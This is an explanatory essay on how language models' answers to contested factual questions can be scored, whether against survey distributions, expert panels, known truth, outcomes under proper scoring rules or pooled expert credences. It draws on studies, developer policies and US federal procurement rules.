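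Specialists who reply to a survey may also differ from those who don't. If 1,000 experts receive a questionnaire, 100 answer and 70 of them agree with a statement, the share who agree among all 1,000 could be anywhere between 7 and 97 per cent. The possible range is much narrower for the Clark Center's panels. If every economist who abstained or gave no opinion agreed, overall agreement would rise from 46 to 64 per cent, which is still enough to change which of two models matches the economists better.

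The Forecasting Research Institute reweighted the replies in its economic study to correct for non-response. As with annotators, the correction works only if the people who replied think like people with similar traits who did not reply.

Expert samples are often small, but the resulting sampling error depends on the population they are meant to represent. If the 41 economists were a random sample of their profession, a share of 11 per cent would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. There is no sampling error if the target is the panel itself, because the panel is then the whole population. The panels are not a random sample of economists. Of the 179 economists in Gürdal and Torul's dataset, 89 come from nine institutions, including Harvard, Chicago and Stanford. A close match with the panels would show that a model answers like leading academics, but economists in government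 or business might answer differently.

Large samples don't remove the problem of selection. With 3,748 AAAS members, the standard error on the GM food question would be only about half a percentage point in a simple random sample. That error is much less important than the doubt about whether AAAS members are the right experts.

### Do models answer like economists?

Gürdal and Torul asked 15 models 885 questions that the Clark Center had put to its panels between 2011 and January 2026. They told each model to answer as an expert academic economist and recorded one answer per question, with output randomness set to zero. Their main measure is the exact match rate, the share of questions on which a model gave the economists' most common answer.

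The table compares this measure with three others for the newest model from each of five companies. Its last two columns are calculated from the study's overall answer shares, leaving out economists who gave no opinion. The Wasserstein distance is normalised:

| Model | Exact match | Correlation with economists' average | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 63.6% | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
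| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.2% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9% | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 51.6% | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Grok 4.1 | 45.2% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

Each of the top three models is best by at least one measure. GPT-5.2 most often gives the economists' most common answer, Gemini's answers rise and fall most closely with the economists' average, and Claude's overall mix of answers is most similar to theirs. The two distances used to compare the overall mix pool all the questions, so errors on different questions can cancel out, and a model could match the economists' mix while agreeing with the wrong statements.

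The exact match rate, like other counts of the most common answer, is a poor measure of how well a model represents disagreement. Economists' own votes matched the panel's most common answer only 52.4 per cent of the time, and 13 of the 15 models matched it more often.

The models also rarely chose "strongly agree", which made up 0.1 per cent of their answers, compared with 16 per cent of answers from economists who gave an opinion. Gürdal and Torul suspected that the models' reasoning was less moderate than their chosen answers, so they compared each model's written explanation with five sample justifications, one for each answer option. They converted the similarities into probabilities for the five options, and "strongly agree" averaged 22.3 per cent.

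The switch to reading the explanations made the models' overall spread of answers more realistic but their answers to individual questions less accurate. Averaged over all 15 models, the total variation distance from the economists' overall answers fell from 0.30 to 0.23. But GPT-5.2's exact match rate fell from 63.6 to 34.9 per cent, and every other model's rate fell too.

The models' errors were larger where the economists were more divided or more often uncertain. After Gürdal and Torul accounted for this, the models' apparent decline on recent questions mostly disappeared. Models also tended to agree more with market-oriented economists than with those who favour government intervention, so a model that matches economists well overall may still match one school better than another.

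### Agreement on averages, too little disagreement

Models' answers also vary less than those of professional philosophers. Shi and Haupt (2026) used seven models to simulate 277 philosophers and found that the models systematically understated how much the philosophers disagreed. In a related test described by Northeastern University, the philosopher David Freeborn gave models a questionnaire from a 2020 survey of philosophers. Most of the models often agreed with one another on questions that divide the profession.

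In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the probabilities behind a ransomware attack. On average, their estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts', but they differed less from one another than the human experts' did. They were also less consistent between questions, sometimes falling as the tasks an AI system could do became harder, while the human experts' estimates of risk rose steadily.

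*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security Surveys* (2026) found that models gave moderate, generic answers even when told to act as different security specialists. Their answers also stayed much the same between survey years, while the human experts' answers changed. A model that repeats widely published advice can therefore match experts' answers one year but fall behind when their opinions change.

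Most of these studies prompt the model to act as an expert and have no public sample, so they can't show whether its default answers are closer to those of experts or the public. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), a study of legal judgements, instead gives models detailed lay identities to move them away from their usual expert manner. It counts a model as aligned if the model's judgements shift in the same direction as people's when the facts of a case change, even if the spread of answers differs.

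### Scientists, laypeople and models on the same findings

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared all three. They showed 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees and two models 18 conclusions from recent research, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Participants rated on five-point scales how broadly each conclusion applied and how credible it was. These are the differences from laypeople when the conclusions were written as plain general statements:

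| Group | How broadly it applies | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Other scientists | −0.23 | −0.12 |
| Other people with graduate degrees | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Both models were more willing than laypeople to generalise and found the conclusions much more credible. They were closer to laypeople than to psychologists or biomedical researchers on both scales only because the scientists differed from laypeople in the opposite direction. On credibility, ChatGPT-5 was 1.05 points from laypeople, more than four times the distance between laypeople and either main group of scientists.

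The definition of an expert can reverse the result for ChatGPT-5. On how broadly the conclusions applied, it was 0.25 from laypeople and 0.21 from people with graduate degrees outside the sciences, so it was slightly closer to that group of "experts". The reversal is well within the margin of error, because the group had only about 20 people. For the same reason, the lack of a statistically significant difference between laypeople and "other scientists" doesn't show that they agree. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their difference on how broadly the conclusions applied runs from about −0.52 to +0.06, which includes the psychologists' −0.32.

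These ratings are averages, so they don't show whether the models reproduced disagreement within any group. Peters and colleagues also asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant result with a medium effect, and for this question the share that chose each answer is available. Of the human participants, 64 per cent preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6 per cent preferred the plain statement "XYZ is an effective treatment". Preferences were similar at every level of expertise. ChatGPT-5 chose the plain statement 52 per cent of the time, so its total variation distance from the human participants as a whole was at least 0.46. DeepSeek chose "This study suggests" 56 per cent of the time, much closer to the human share. On this question, replacing the public with experts would change the distance little, and far less than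 changing the model would.

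## Should a model match anyone's spread of opinion on a contested factual question?

A pluralism score treats some group's answers as the standard. A contested factual question has a true answer that many people dispute, so part of the group is wrong, and a model must be wrong equally often to get a perfect score. If GM food is safe, a model that matched the US public of 2014 would give an answer other than "safe" 63 per cent of the time. Whether that is a fault depends mostly on what the user wants from the model.

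### Simulating the public and answering its questions

The clearest case for matching is research in which a model stands in for a population. Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism crucial for such work, including simulations of whole societies and studies of the internet as a cultural artefact. For this purpose, the model has to reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose a survey designer wants to drop any question from a science quiz that nearly everyone gets right. In 2014, 65 per cent of US adults told Pew that humans have evolved. If the designer tested this question on a model that always gave the scientific answer, it would look too easy and the designer would drop it, even though about a third of the public does not give that answer.

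A model should still give the correct answer, rather than repeat the public's mistakes, when someone sincerely asks whether humans evolved. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, draws a distinction that separates these uses. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true, but not performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as lines in a role-play or a persuasive essay that the user requested. A model that gives a false answer while simulating a survey respondent is making a performative assertion, but if it gave the same answer to a worried shopper, it would be sincerely asserting something false.

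The survey designer may not need false answers. A model can truthfully say that "about 65 per cent of Americans would say that humans have evolved" without asserting anything false about evolution, even though part of the public is wrong. Repeated answers are necessary only when the research depends on individual simulated people, as in a study of which beliefs go together.

Santurkar and colleagues present OpinionQA as a probe and not a target. In their view, its questions have no correct answer, unlike those in factual question answering. They note that even on matters of opinion, closer agreement with a group can be undesirable, for example when the group holds racist views. Their work therefore does not support training a model to match the public on factual questions, which do have correct answers.

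### A false answer in proportion to its popularity

The main objection to matching as a rule for answering people is that a false answer remains false however many people accept it. If a tenth of the population holds a false belief and a million people ask about it, a matching model gives the false answer to about 100,000 of them. The table adds the two groups from the GM food question, on the assumption that the food is safe and that every other answer is wrong:

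| Reference population | Share giving a wrong answer | Wrong answers per million askers | Chance that someone who asks twice gets one right and one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented public | 10% | 100,000 | 18% |
| AAAS members, GM food | 12% | 120,000 | 21% |
| US adults, GM food | 63% | 630,000 | 47% |

Using scientists instead of the public as the reference population cuts the number of wrong answers by four-fifths, but 120,000 people still get a wrong answer, even though the most common answer among the scientists was right.

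Sorensen and colleagues concede that a model that matches a population's opinions will spread harmful ones in proportion to their popularity, and that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

Matching the spread of opinion would make a model less accurate than always giving the most popular answer, even if popularity were an excellent guide to truth. Suppose that answers chosen by 70 per cent of people are true 70 per cent of the time. On yes-or-no questions with that split, a model that always gave the more popular answer would be right 70 per cent of the time. A model that matched the split would be right only 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because it would give the less likely answer in three replies out of ten.

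Asking a model that matches the public's spread of opinion is no worse than asking a random member of the public, but few people consult a model as they would a random stranger. Anthropic compares the trust it hopes for with the trust people place in a good doctor or an encyclopedia, and adds that such trust is appropriate only if the source is reliable.

### Who decides which beliefs are false?

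A company that trains its model to reject false beliefs has to decide which beliefs are false, and because so many people use these models, that decision could shape public debate. Anthropic acknowledges that because Claude talks with so many people at once, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI has a related worry about values. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI's models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Matching a published survey seems to let a company avoid making such decisions, because the numbers come from the public and anyone can check them.

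A company that matches its model to a survey still has to choose whom to survey, how to word the questions and what to do with "not sure" answers. It could publish that one population and set of rules, which would be easier to inspect than thousands of separate judgements about what is true. But it could gain much of this advantage by publishing the evidence and sources behind its factual answers instead.

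Matching would also let anyone who can move public opinion change the model's answers without persuading the company or anyone with relevant knowledge. If an advertising campaign raised the share of the public holding a false belief from 10 to 30 per cent, a model updated to match the new survey would give the false answer three times as often.

### Mistaken experts and one answer for everyone

Another argument for matching is that experts have been wrong. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, and a model that repeated their view to everyone would have spread an error with great confidence.

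Expert error is a reason to match the public only if the public is right more often. Suppose that experts are nearly unanimous on a set of yes-or-no questions and wrong on one in 20, while the public splits evenly on all of them. A model that follows the experts is right 95 per cent of the time, and a model that matches the public is right half the time. The matching model does better on the one question in 20 that the experts get wrong, but worse on the other 19.

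Because experts can be wrong, a model does better to follow the evidence and admit doubt. Anthropic wants Claude's confidence to reflect evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason. A model can then say that the experts may be wrong without judging how likely that is by how many people reject their view.

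The worry about uniform answers is harder to dismiss. Sorensen and colleagues argue that AI systems should reflect human diversity. They cite research in which exposure to diverse ideas improves deliberation, and work on algorithmic monocultures, where unfairness increases because many decision-makers rely on the same system. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging a "homogenization of views".

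A simple model shows how much this matters on factual questions. Suppose that a share b of the public holds a false belief, and that each year a random fraction r of people adopt whatever answer an AI system gives them. If the system matches the public, people adopt the false belief as often as they abandon it, and b stays the same on average. If the system gives everyone a single answer, which has a probability q of being wrong, the expected share of people in error after t years is:

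(1 − r)^t b + (1 − (1 − r)^t) q

With b = 10 per cent, r = 10 per cent and t = 10 years, the share in error falls to 3.5 per cent if the single answer is right and rises to 69 per cent if it is wrong. On average, the single answer leaves fewer people in error when q is smaller than b, that is, when the system is less likely to be wrong than a random member of the public.

This condition is easy to meet on a question such as whether humans have evolved, but harder where the evidence is thin or the public's belief is already mostly right. The two approaches also differ in risk, which the averages don't show. Matching preserves existing errors but adds no new ones on average, while a single wrong answer could eventually mislead almost everyone. Someone who thinks the same number of errors is much worse when they are shared than when they are scattered could reasonably prefer matching even when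 q is somewhat below b.

The calculation assumes that people adopt an answer without examining it. They would be less likely to do so if the answer came with reasons, sources and an honest statement of doubt, which would reduce the danger of giving everyone the same answer. Matching also does little for deliberation, because although it keeps beliefs diverse across the population, each person receives one randomly selected answer and may never see the case for another. To expose people to other views, the model would have to present several in the same reply, which is called Overton pluralism.

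### "Correct" and "reasonable" answers

Sorensen and colleagues' remedy is to filter out answers that are not reasonable. How well this works on factual questions depends on two definitions:

- An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if "the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree".
- An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". Developers may add restrictions, for example on grounds of safety.

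The definitions of "correct" and "reasonable" both let an answer qualify through either evidence or popularity. A false belief could therefore count as correct if almost everyone shares it, or as reasonable, with no evidence behind it, if a third of the public does. In the United States in 2014, both "GM food is safe" and "GM food is unsafe" could well have counted as reasonable on popularity alone.

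On factual questions, an answer with suggestive evidence already counts as reasonable, even if only 3 per cent of people accept it. Counting popular answers as reasonable too therefore adds only answers that lack even suggestive evidence, which a filter for false beliefs should remove.

Sorensen and colleagues can be read more charitably, since they introduce reasonable answers for questions that have no single established correct answer. If the evidence for evolution is conclusive, the question has a correct answer and the window of reasonable answers does not apply, however many people reject evolution. This reading handles the clearest cases but helps less with food safety, because no study can conclusively show that a food will never harm anyone. Someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough, so the filter restores the power to judge which beliefs are false, which matching was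 supposed to take from developers.

Sorensen and colleagues propose two ways to find the window of reasonable answers. Researchers could collect answers from a population, group similar ones and then poll people on which are reasonable, keeping those with enough support. Alternatively, they could filter the answers from the top down. The poll's result depends on the threshold, since a false answer with 12 per cent support would pass at 10 per cent but not at 20 per cent. Expert annotators could judge answers by evidence instead, but Sorensen and colleagues note that this may be hard to do at scale.

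Filtering also worsens the pluralism score, because it moves the model's total variation distance from the public up to the share of opinion removed. If people split 50/40/10 between three answers and the filter removes the third, rescaling the others gives about 56/44, which is a distance of 0.10. If a filter left only "safe" on the GM food question, the distance from the 2014 public would be 0.63. A filtered model therefore scores worse when the error it leaves out is more widespread, so a low score on a factual question may mean only that the filter worked.

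### False balance

Presenting several views in one reply avoids giving some people a false answer with nothing to correct it, but it can give a false impression of how much support each view has. Researchers have studied this problem, known as false balance, in journalism. Sorensen and colleagues warn that Overton-pluralistic models could contribute to it if the window of reasonable answers is badly defined. They cite *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 work on newspaper coverage of global warming, and a later paper by Imundo and Rapp (2021).

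Giving opposing answers equal space is most misleading where experts agree most. If a reader takes equal space to mean equal support, their estimate is off by 5 points when experts split 55/45. On human evolution, where 98 per cent of AAAS members gave the same answer, it would be off by 48.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support would correct this, but someone would first have to decide whose support counts. Doubts about GM food would have filled 63 per cent of a reply based on public opinion in 2014, but 12 per cent of one based on the views of AAAS members. A reader could not tell from the amount of space alone which group the model had used, or whether the doubts rested on evidence.

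Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, although they noted in 2024 that language models struggled to do this. Support and certainty are also different quantities. If every expert on a panel thinks a claim is 80 per cent likely to be true, support for the claim is unanimous but certainty is only 80 per cent. If 80 per cent of the experts are sure that it is true and the rest are sure that it is false, support is 80 per cent and every expert is certain. A reader told only "80 per cent" could not tell which situation was meant.

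Unlike false balance, which overstates a dispute to every reader, a distributionally pluralistic model hides the dispute from each reader because it gives one answer at a time. A person who receives the false answer sees no competing view, no mention of evidence and no sign that another user got the opposite answer.

### Is it safe, and should the law require a label?

Some arguments over facts are partly arguments over values, and public opinion has a much better claim on values. The debate about a GM food contains at least four questions:

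| Question | What would help to answer it | What public opinion contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Does eating the food make people ill? | Trials and health records | What people believe, but little about whether they are right |
| How much risk is acceptable? | A judgement about costs and benefits | What the people who bear the risk will accept |
| Would a label change what people buy? | Sales data and experiments | Some evidence, since buyers know something of their own habits |
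| Should the law require a label? | The answers above, plus a view on consumers' rights | What people want to know and what they would pay for it |

If everyone in a country came to believe that a contaminated food was safe, it would still make people ill. But the value of a label depends partly on what shoppers want, since there would be little reason to print how growers had produced a food if nobody wanted to know. A person can accept that a food is safe and still want the label, for religious reasons or because they object to the company that sells the seed.

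Even on the labelling question, answering at random in proportion to public opinion would serve people poorly. If 70 per cent of the public wanted labels, a model that matched this split would tell three users in ten that the law should not require them, without giving a reason. Reporting the split and explaining the main arguments would respect public opinion better. Popularity does not settle a question of value, since a majority can favour a policy that treats a minority unfairly. Opinion matters more here than on a factual question because people's wishes are relevant to the answer.

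A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, recommends that models explicitly separate empirical claims from value judgements and point out where values conflict. The commenter thinks that vaguely presenting "both sides" is a common habit of institutions that fear looking biased, and is not good enough when the stakes are high. For GM food, a model could report what studies have found about illness and then explain that people who agree on those findings still disagree about whether to label the food.

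The boundary between factual questions and value judgements is not always clear. "Safe" means something like "no more dangerous than we should accept", so it contains a value judgement. Two people may agree that a food causes one illness per million meals but disagree about whether to call it safe. The model can give the rate and let readers decide whether to call the food safe.

The harder problem is how sure someone should be before they state a conclusion at all, which philosophers of science call inductive risk. Let p be the probability that a food is harmful, H the cost of calling a harmful food safe, and B the cost of calling a harmless food unsafe. Calling the food safe has an expected cost of pH, and calling it unsafe has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Calling it safe is the better choice when:

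p < B / (B + H)

Suppose two people agree that a food has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. One thinks a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so their threshold is 10 per cent and they call the food safe. The other thinks it is 99 times as bad, so their threshold is 1 per cent and they don't call it safe. They disagree about whether the food is safe, which looks like a purely factual question, even though their beliefs about the evidence are identical.

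The complaint that experts mix values into factual claims is strongest when it concerns risk tolerance. If food scientists tolerate more risk than the public does, part of the gap between their answers could reflect different thresholds for calling a food safe, rather than a mistake by either group. That doesn't mean a model should answer "safe" as often as the public does. The survey shares combine people who have a low threshold with people who have a false belief about the probability of harm, and the totals don't separate them. A model could state the probability and explain how the conclusion changes with the threshold, so that opinion bears only on the choice of threshold.

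Some questions are hard to treat even this way. Whether students are "better off" with school vouchers depends on how much weight test scores should have against parents' freedom to choose, and researchers make such choices before they collect any data. Selecting facts also takes judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* criticises the idea that a chatbot can supply "important context" without entering the controversy. Two replies about GM food might contain only true sentences and still leave different impressions if one opened with crop yields and the other with the market power of seed companies. No version of such answers is neutral, but a model can state which definition it is using and how the answer would change under another.

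### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution calls for factual accuracy on politically sensitive topics, and for several perspectives where there is a "lack of empirical or moral consensus". So if a factual question has an established answer, public disagreement alone does not require Claude to present both sides. The passage does not specify whose consensus counts, but Anthropic also instructs Claude to be calibrated, even when that means disagreeing with official bodies, which implies that agreement among authorities is not decisive either.

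Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should give balanced information, avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints if a user asks. Anthropic also rules out deliberately vague answers given only to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". A model that answered "opinions differ" to every disputed factual question would look balanced but break this rule.

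In an exercise similar to the example of a million askers, Anthropic's constitution suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. A model that matches a spread of opinion also follows a policy, but its policy gives some of the 1,000 users a false answer for reasons unrelated to their needs.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) presented a major update as a commitment to intellectual freedom, meaning that people should be able to explore and debate ideas with OpenAI's models without arbitrary restrictions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in that version, including "Do not lie", "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". These three are user-level rules, which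 are defaults a user can change. Under another guideline, no topic is off limits, apart from the Spec's rules against harmful content.

Both companies let customers change how a model handles disagreement. Anthropic allows operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, to switch off balanced perspectives, for example in a tool for debate practice. An instruction to imitate a survey population is a similar request. The model would then match that population's spread of opinion because a customer asked for it, not as its ordinary way of answering questions.

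### US federal rules on truth and neutrality

The US government has set its own standard for the language models it buys. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It directs agencies to buy only models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must be truthful when users ask for factual information or analysis. They must put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".
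- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should express doubt when reliable information is incomplete or conflicting; widespread public disagreement is not enough. A model that answered factual questions in proportion to public opinion would break this principle each time it gave a false answer. A researcher could still ask it to simulate voters, because it would then be giving those judgements on request.

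The two principles can conflict because the order treats some partly empirical matters as ideology. Its description of DEI includes suppressing facts about race or sex, but also using concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers can study whether unconscious bias affects hiring. If a model accurately reported evidence that it does, officials might disagree about whether the answer reflected scientific inquiry or dogma.

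*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is a memo that tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out presidential policy. The memo restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". It requires vendors to supply documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and to give users a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask how the model responds when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or "subject to individual interpretation". The memo sets no pass mark for accuracy or neutrality. It governs only what agencies buy, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

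The contract language has since become less specific. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, published a first draft of its clause in March 2026. A revised draft in June kept the two principles but removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the law firm Crowell's alert *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency then issued a version it can use immediately, before formal rulemaking.

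That version becomes mandatory on 19 October. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* describes its main terms. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The clause drops most references to "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

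Critics fear that this last phrase gives officials the same kind of power that defenders of matching fear companies have. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "ideological" means different things to different people, and that the government could use the label to reject companies over particular content. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the shorter clause but warned that an administration with a political agenda could broadly interpret even the wording on accuracy.

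How officials test for bias will matter as much as the wording. Vought's memo mentions pairs of prompts on political topics, which an evaluator can use to check whether a model treats two sides alike. This works well for a pair that asks for the best arguments for and against a labelling law, but badly for a pair that asks for evidence that humans evolved and evidence that they did not, because an accurate model should give unequal answers. An evaluator who does not separate factual pairs from value pairs will record that accuracy as bias.

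## What else could answers to contested factual questions be scored against?

Factual questions, unlike questions of taste, have right answers. When the answer is settled, researchers can score a model directly against it. If it is still unsettled, they can wait for an outcome, use experts' probabilities, look for signs that the majority is mistaken, or check how accurately the model describes the disagreement.

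### The known truth

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a test on which imitating people lowers the score. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said that the mirror would shatter. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the text the model learned from.

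The best of the models Lin and colleagues tested, all now outdated, was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones in the same family, perhaps because they had learned people's misconceptions more thoroughly. The questions were unusually hard for GPT-3 because Lin and colleagues had removed many that it consistently got right.

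An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that always replied "No comment" would get a perfect score. A score against the truth therefore needs a second measure, such as informativeness, which Lin and colleagues also rated. At best, 21 per cent of GPT-3's answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87 per cent of the person's.

Larger models no longer do worse on TruthfulQA, and the strongest are close to the human baseline. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes it as still the standard test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but its scores have become harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators then released a version that pairs one true answer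 with one false one.

The new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo and colleagues trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length and the number of negative words. Without seeing the questions, it correctly labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers as true or false, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The word "nothing", for example, appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a denial is often the right response to a misconception, but a model that had only learned to prefer denials would look truthful.

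Removing the pairs that most reinforced these patterns left 476 of the 790 and reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2 per cent. The cleaned set keeps only one of the ten politics questions and three of the 16 on nutrition, so it is of little use for some subjects where people dispute the facts. Two other problems remain. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of contamination, meaning models may have seen the test during training.

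The main limit on scoring answers against the truth is that someone has to know the truth. Lin and colleagues had two outside researchers check samples of TruthfulQA, and the results suggested that they disagreed with 6 to 7 per cent of the reference answers, though some of this was probably due to the checkers' own mistakes. On questions that divide experts, the answer key would be much less reliable, and a high score might show only that the model agreed with whoever wrote the key.

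### Outcomes and proper scoring rules

Some open questions will have a known answer later, such as whether a drug will pass its trial. A model can state its credence, the probability it assigns to the claim, and researchers can score that number once the result is in. They need a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets the best expected score by stating its real credence.

Two common proper rules are log loss, −ln q, and the Brier score, (1 − q)², where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better for both. To see why the Brier score is proper, suppose that your credence in a claim is p but you state q. Your expected loss is:

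p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only if you state p. The second depends only on your own uncertainty, so nothing you say can reduce it.

Most of the distances used for pluralism scores are not proper when the target is a single outcome. Total variation distance becomes 1 − q. If your credence is 0.7 and you say so, your expected distance is 0.42, but if you claim to be certain, it falls to 0.30. These are the statements that minimise the expected loss for someone with a credence of 0.7 on a yes-or-no question:

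| Measure of distance from the outcome | Best probability to state |
|---|---|
| Log loss, or KL with the outcome first | 0.70 |
| Brier score | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | about 0.82 |
| Total variation, or normalised Wasserstein | 1 |
| KL with the forecast first | none, because every statement has an infinite expected loss |

A researcher who replaced the survey with the true outcomes but kept the old metric could therefore end up rewarding overconfidence.

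KL divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratios of their probabilities, is the exception when the target comes first. Its link to log loss also explains what happens when the target is a set of votes. If P is the distribution of votes and Q is the model's distribution, the average log loss over the individual votes is:

−Σ P(y) ln Q(y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y) + Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

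The first term on the right is the entropy of the votes, and the second is KL(P‖Q). The entropy is the same for every model, so log loss on individual votes ranks models in the same order as human-first KL. Both are lowest when the model's probabilities equal the vote shares.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people endorse a claim that is in fact true:

| Model's probability for the claim | Log loss against votes | Of which KL | Log loss against the truth |
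|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | 0 |

The best answer is 0.8 when scored against the votes and 1 when scored against the truth. A base model's training resembles scoring against the votes, because it minimises log loss on text that people wrote. This training pushes the model to repeat a misconception about as often as the text does, which is the effect that TruthfulQA measures.

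A model that doesn't know whether the claim is true can't safely state 1. If its credence is 0.8, doing so carries a 20 per cent chance of an infinite loss. Under a proper scoring rule, no stated probability has a lower expected loss than 0.8, and the model can reduce that loss further only by learning more.

Telling a good forecaster from a slightly worse one takes many outcomes. Suppose each event in a series has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and one model assigns every event a probability of 0.6 while another assigns 0.8. The second model is overconfident, but it scores better whenever an event happens, which is 60 per cent of the time. The first model's expected lead in log loss would reach twice its standard error only after about 85 independent events.

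The model also has to give a probability, because "yes" alone doesn't show how confident it is. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a case in which GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Yes" when asked whether AI systems would pass 90 per cent on a coding benchmark by June 2025. The scores in its evidence only reached about 85 per cent, but it reasoned that a pass was "more likely than not". Its log loss would have been 0.80 if it had stated a probability of 0.55 and 4.6 if it had stated 0.99, though its accuracy would have been the same in both cases.

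Many contested questions never have an outcome that settles them. Historians may never find out why a particular war began, and nobody can rerun the past decade to see how a country's economy would have fared under a different tax.

### Ten experts at 60 per cent

Where no outcome is available, answers could be scored against experts' credences, but surveys usually collect experts' votes instead. If ten experts each think a claim is 60 per cent likely to be true, all ten will say "yes" when asked whether it is true, so the vote will be 100 per cent even though the average credence is 60 per cent.

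Suppose every expert would vote "yes" on a claim, but none is certain and their average credence is 60 per cent. A model that matched the vote would say "yes" every time and sound more certain than any of the experts. If it were scored against the average credence instead, it would do best to say that the claim is about 60 per cent likely, which is different from answering "yes" 60 per cent of the time.

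Opinion pooling combines several people's credences into one number. The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converts the result back into a probability. If one expert says 99 per cent and another says 50, then with equal weights the linear pool is 74.5 per cent and the logarithmic pool is about 91. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to people who are nearly certain. A single expert who says 0 makes it 0, unless another says 1, in which case the pool is undefined.

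Under both log loss and the Brier score, the linear pool never scores worse than the average of its members' scores. If two experts say 0.9 and 0.5 and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The pooled forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09. The better expert still beats the pool, but people often don't know in advance who that will be.

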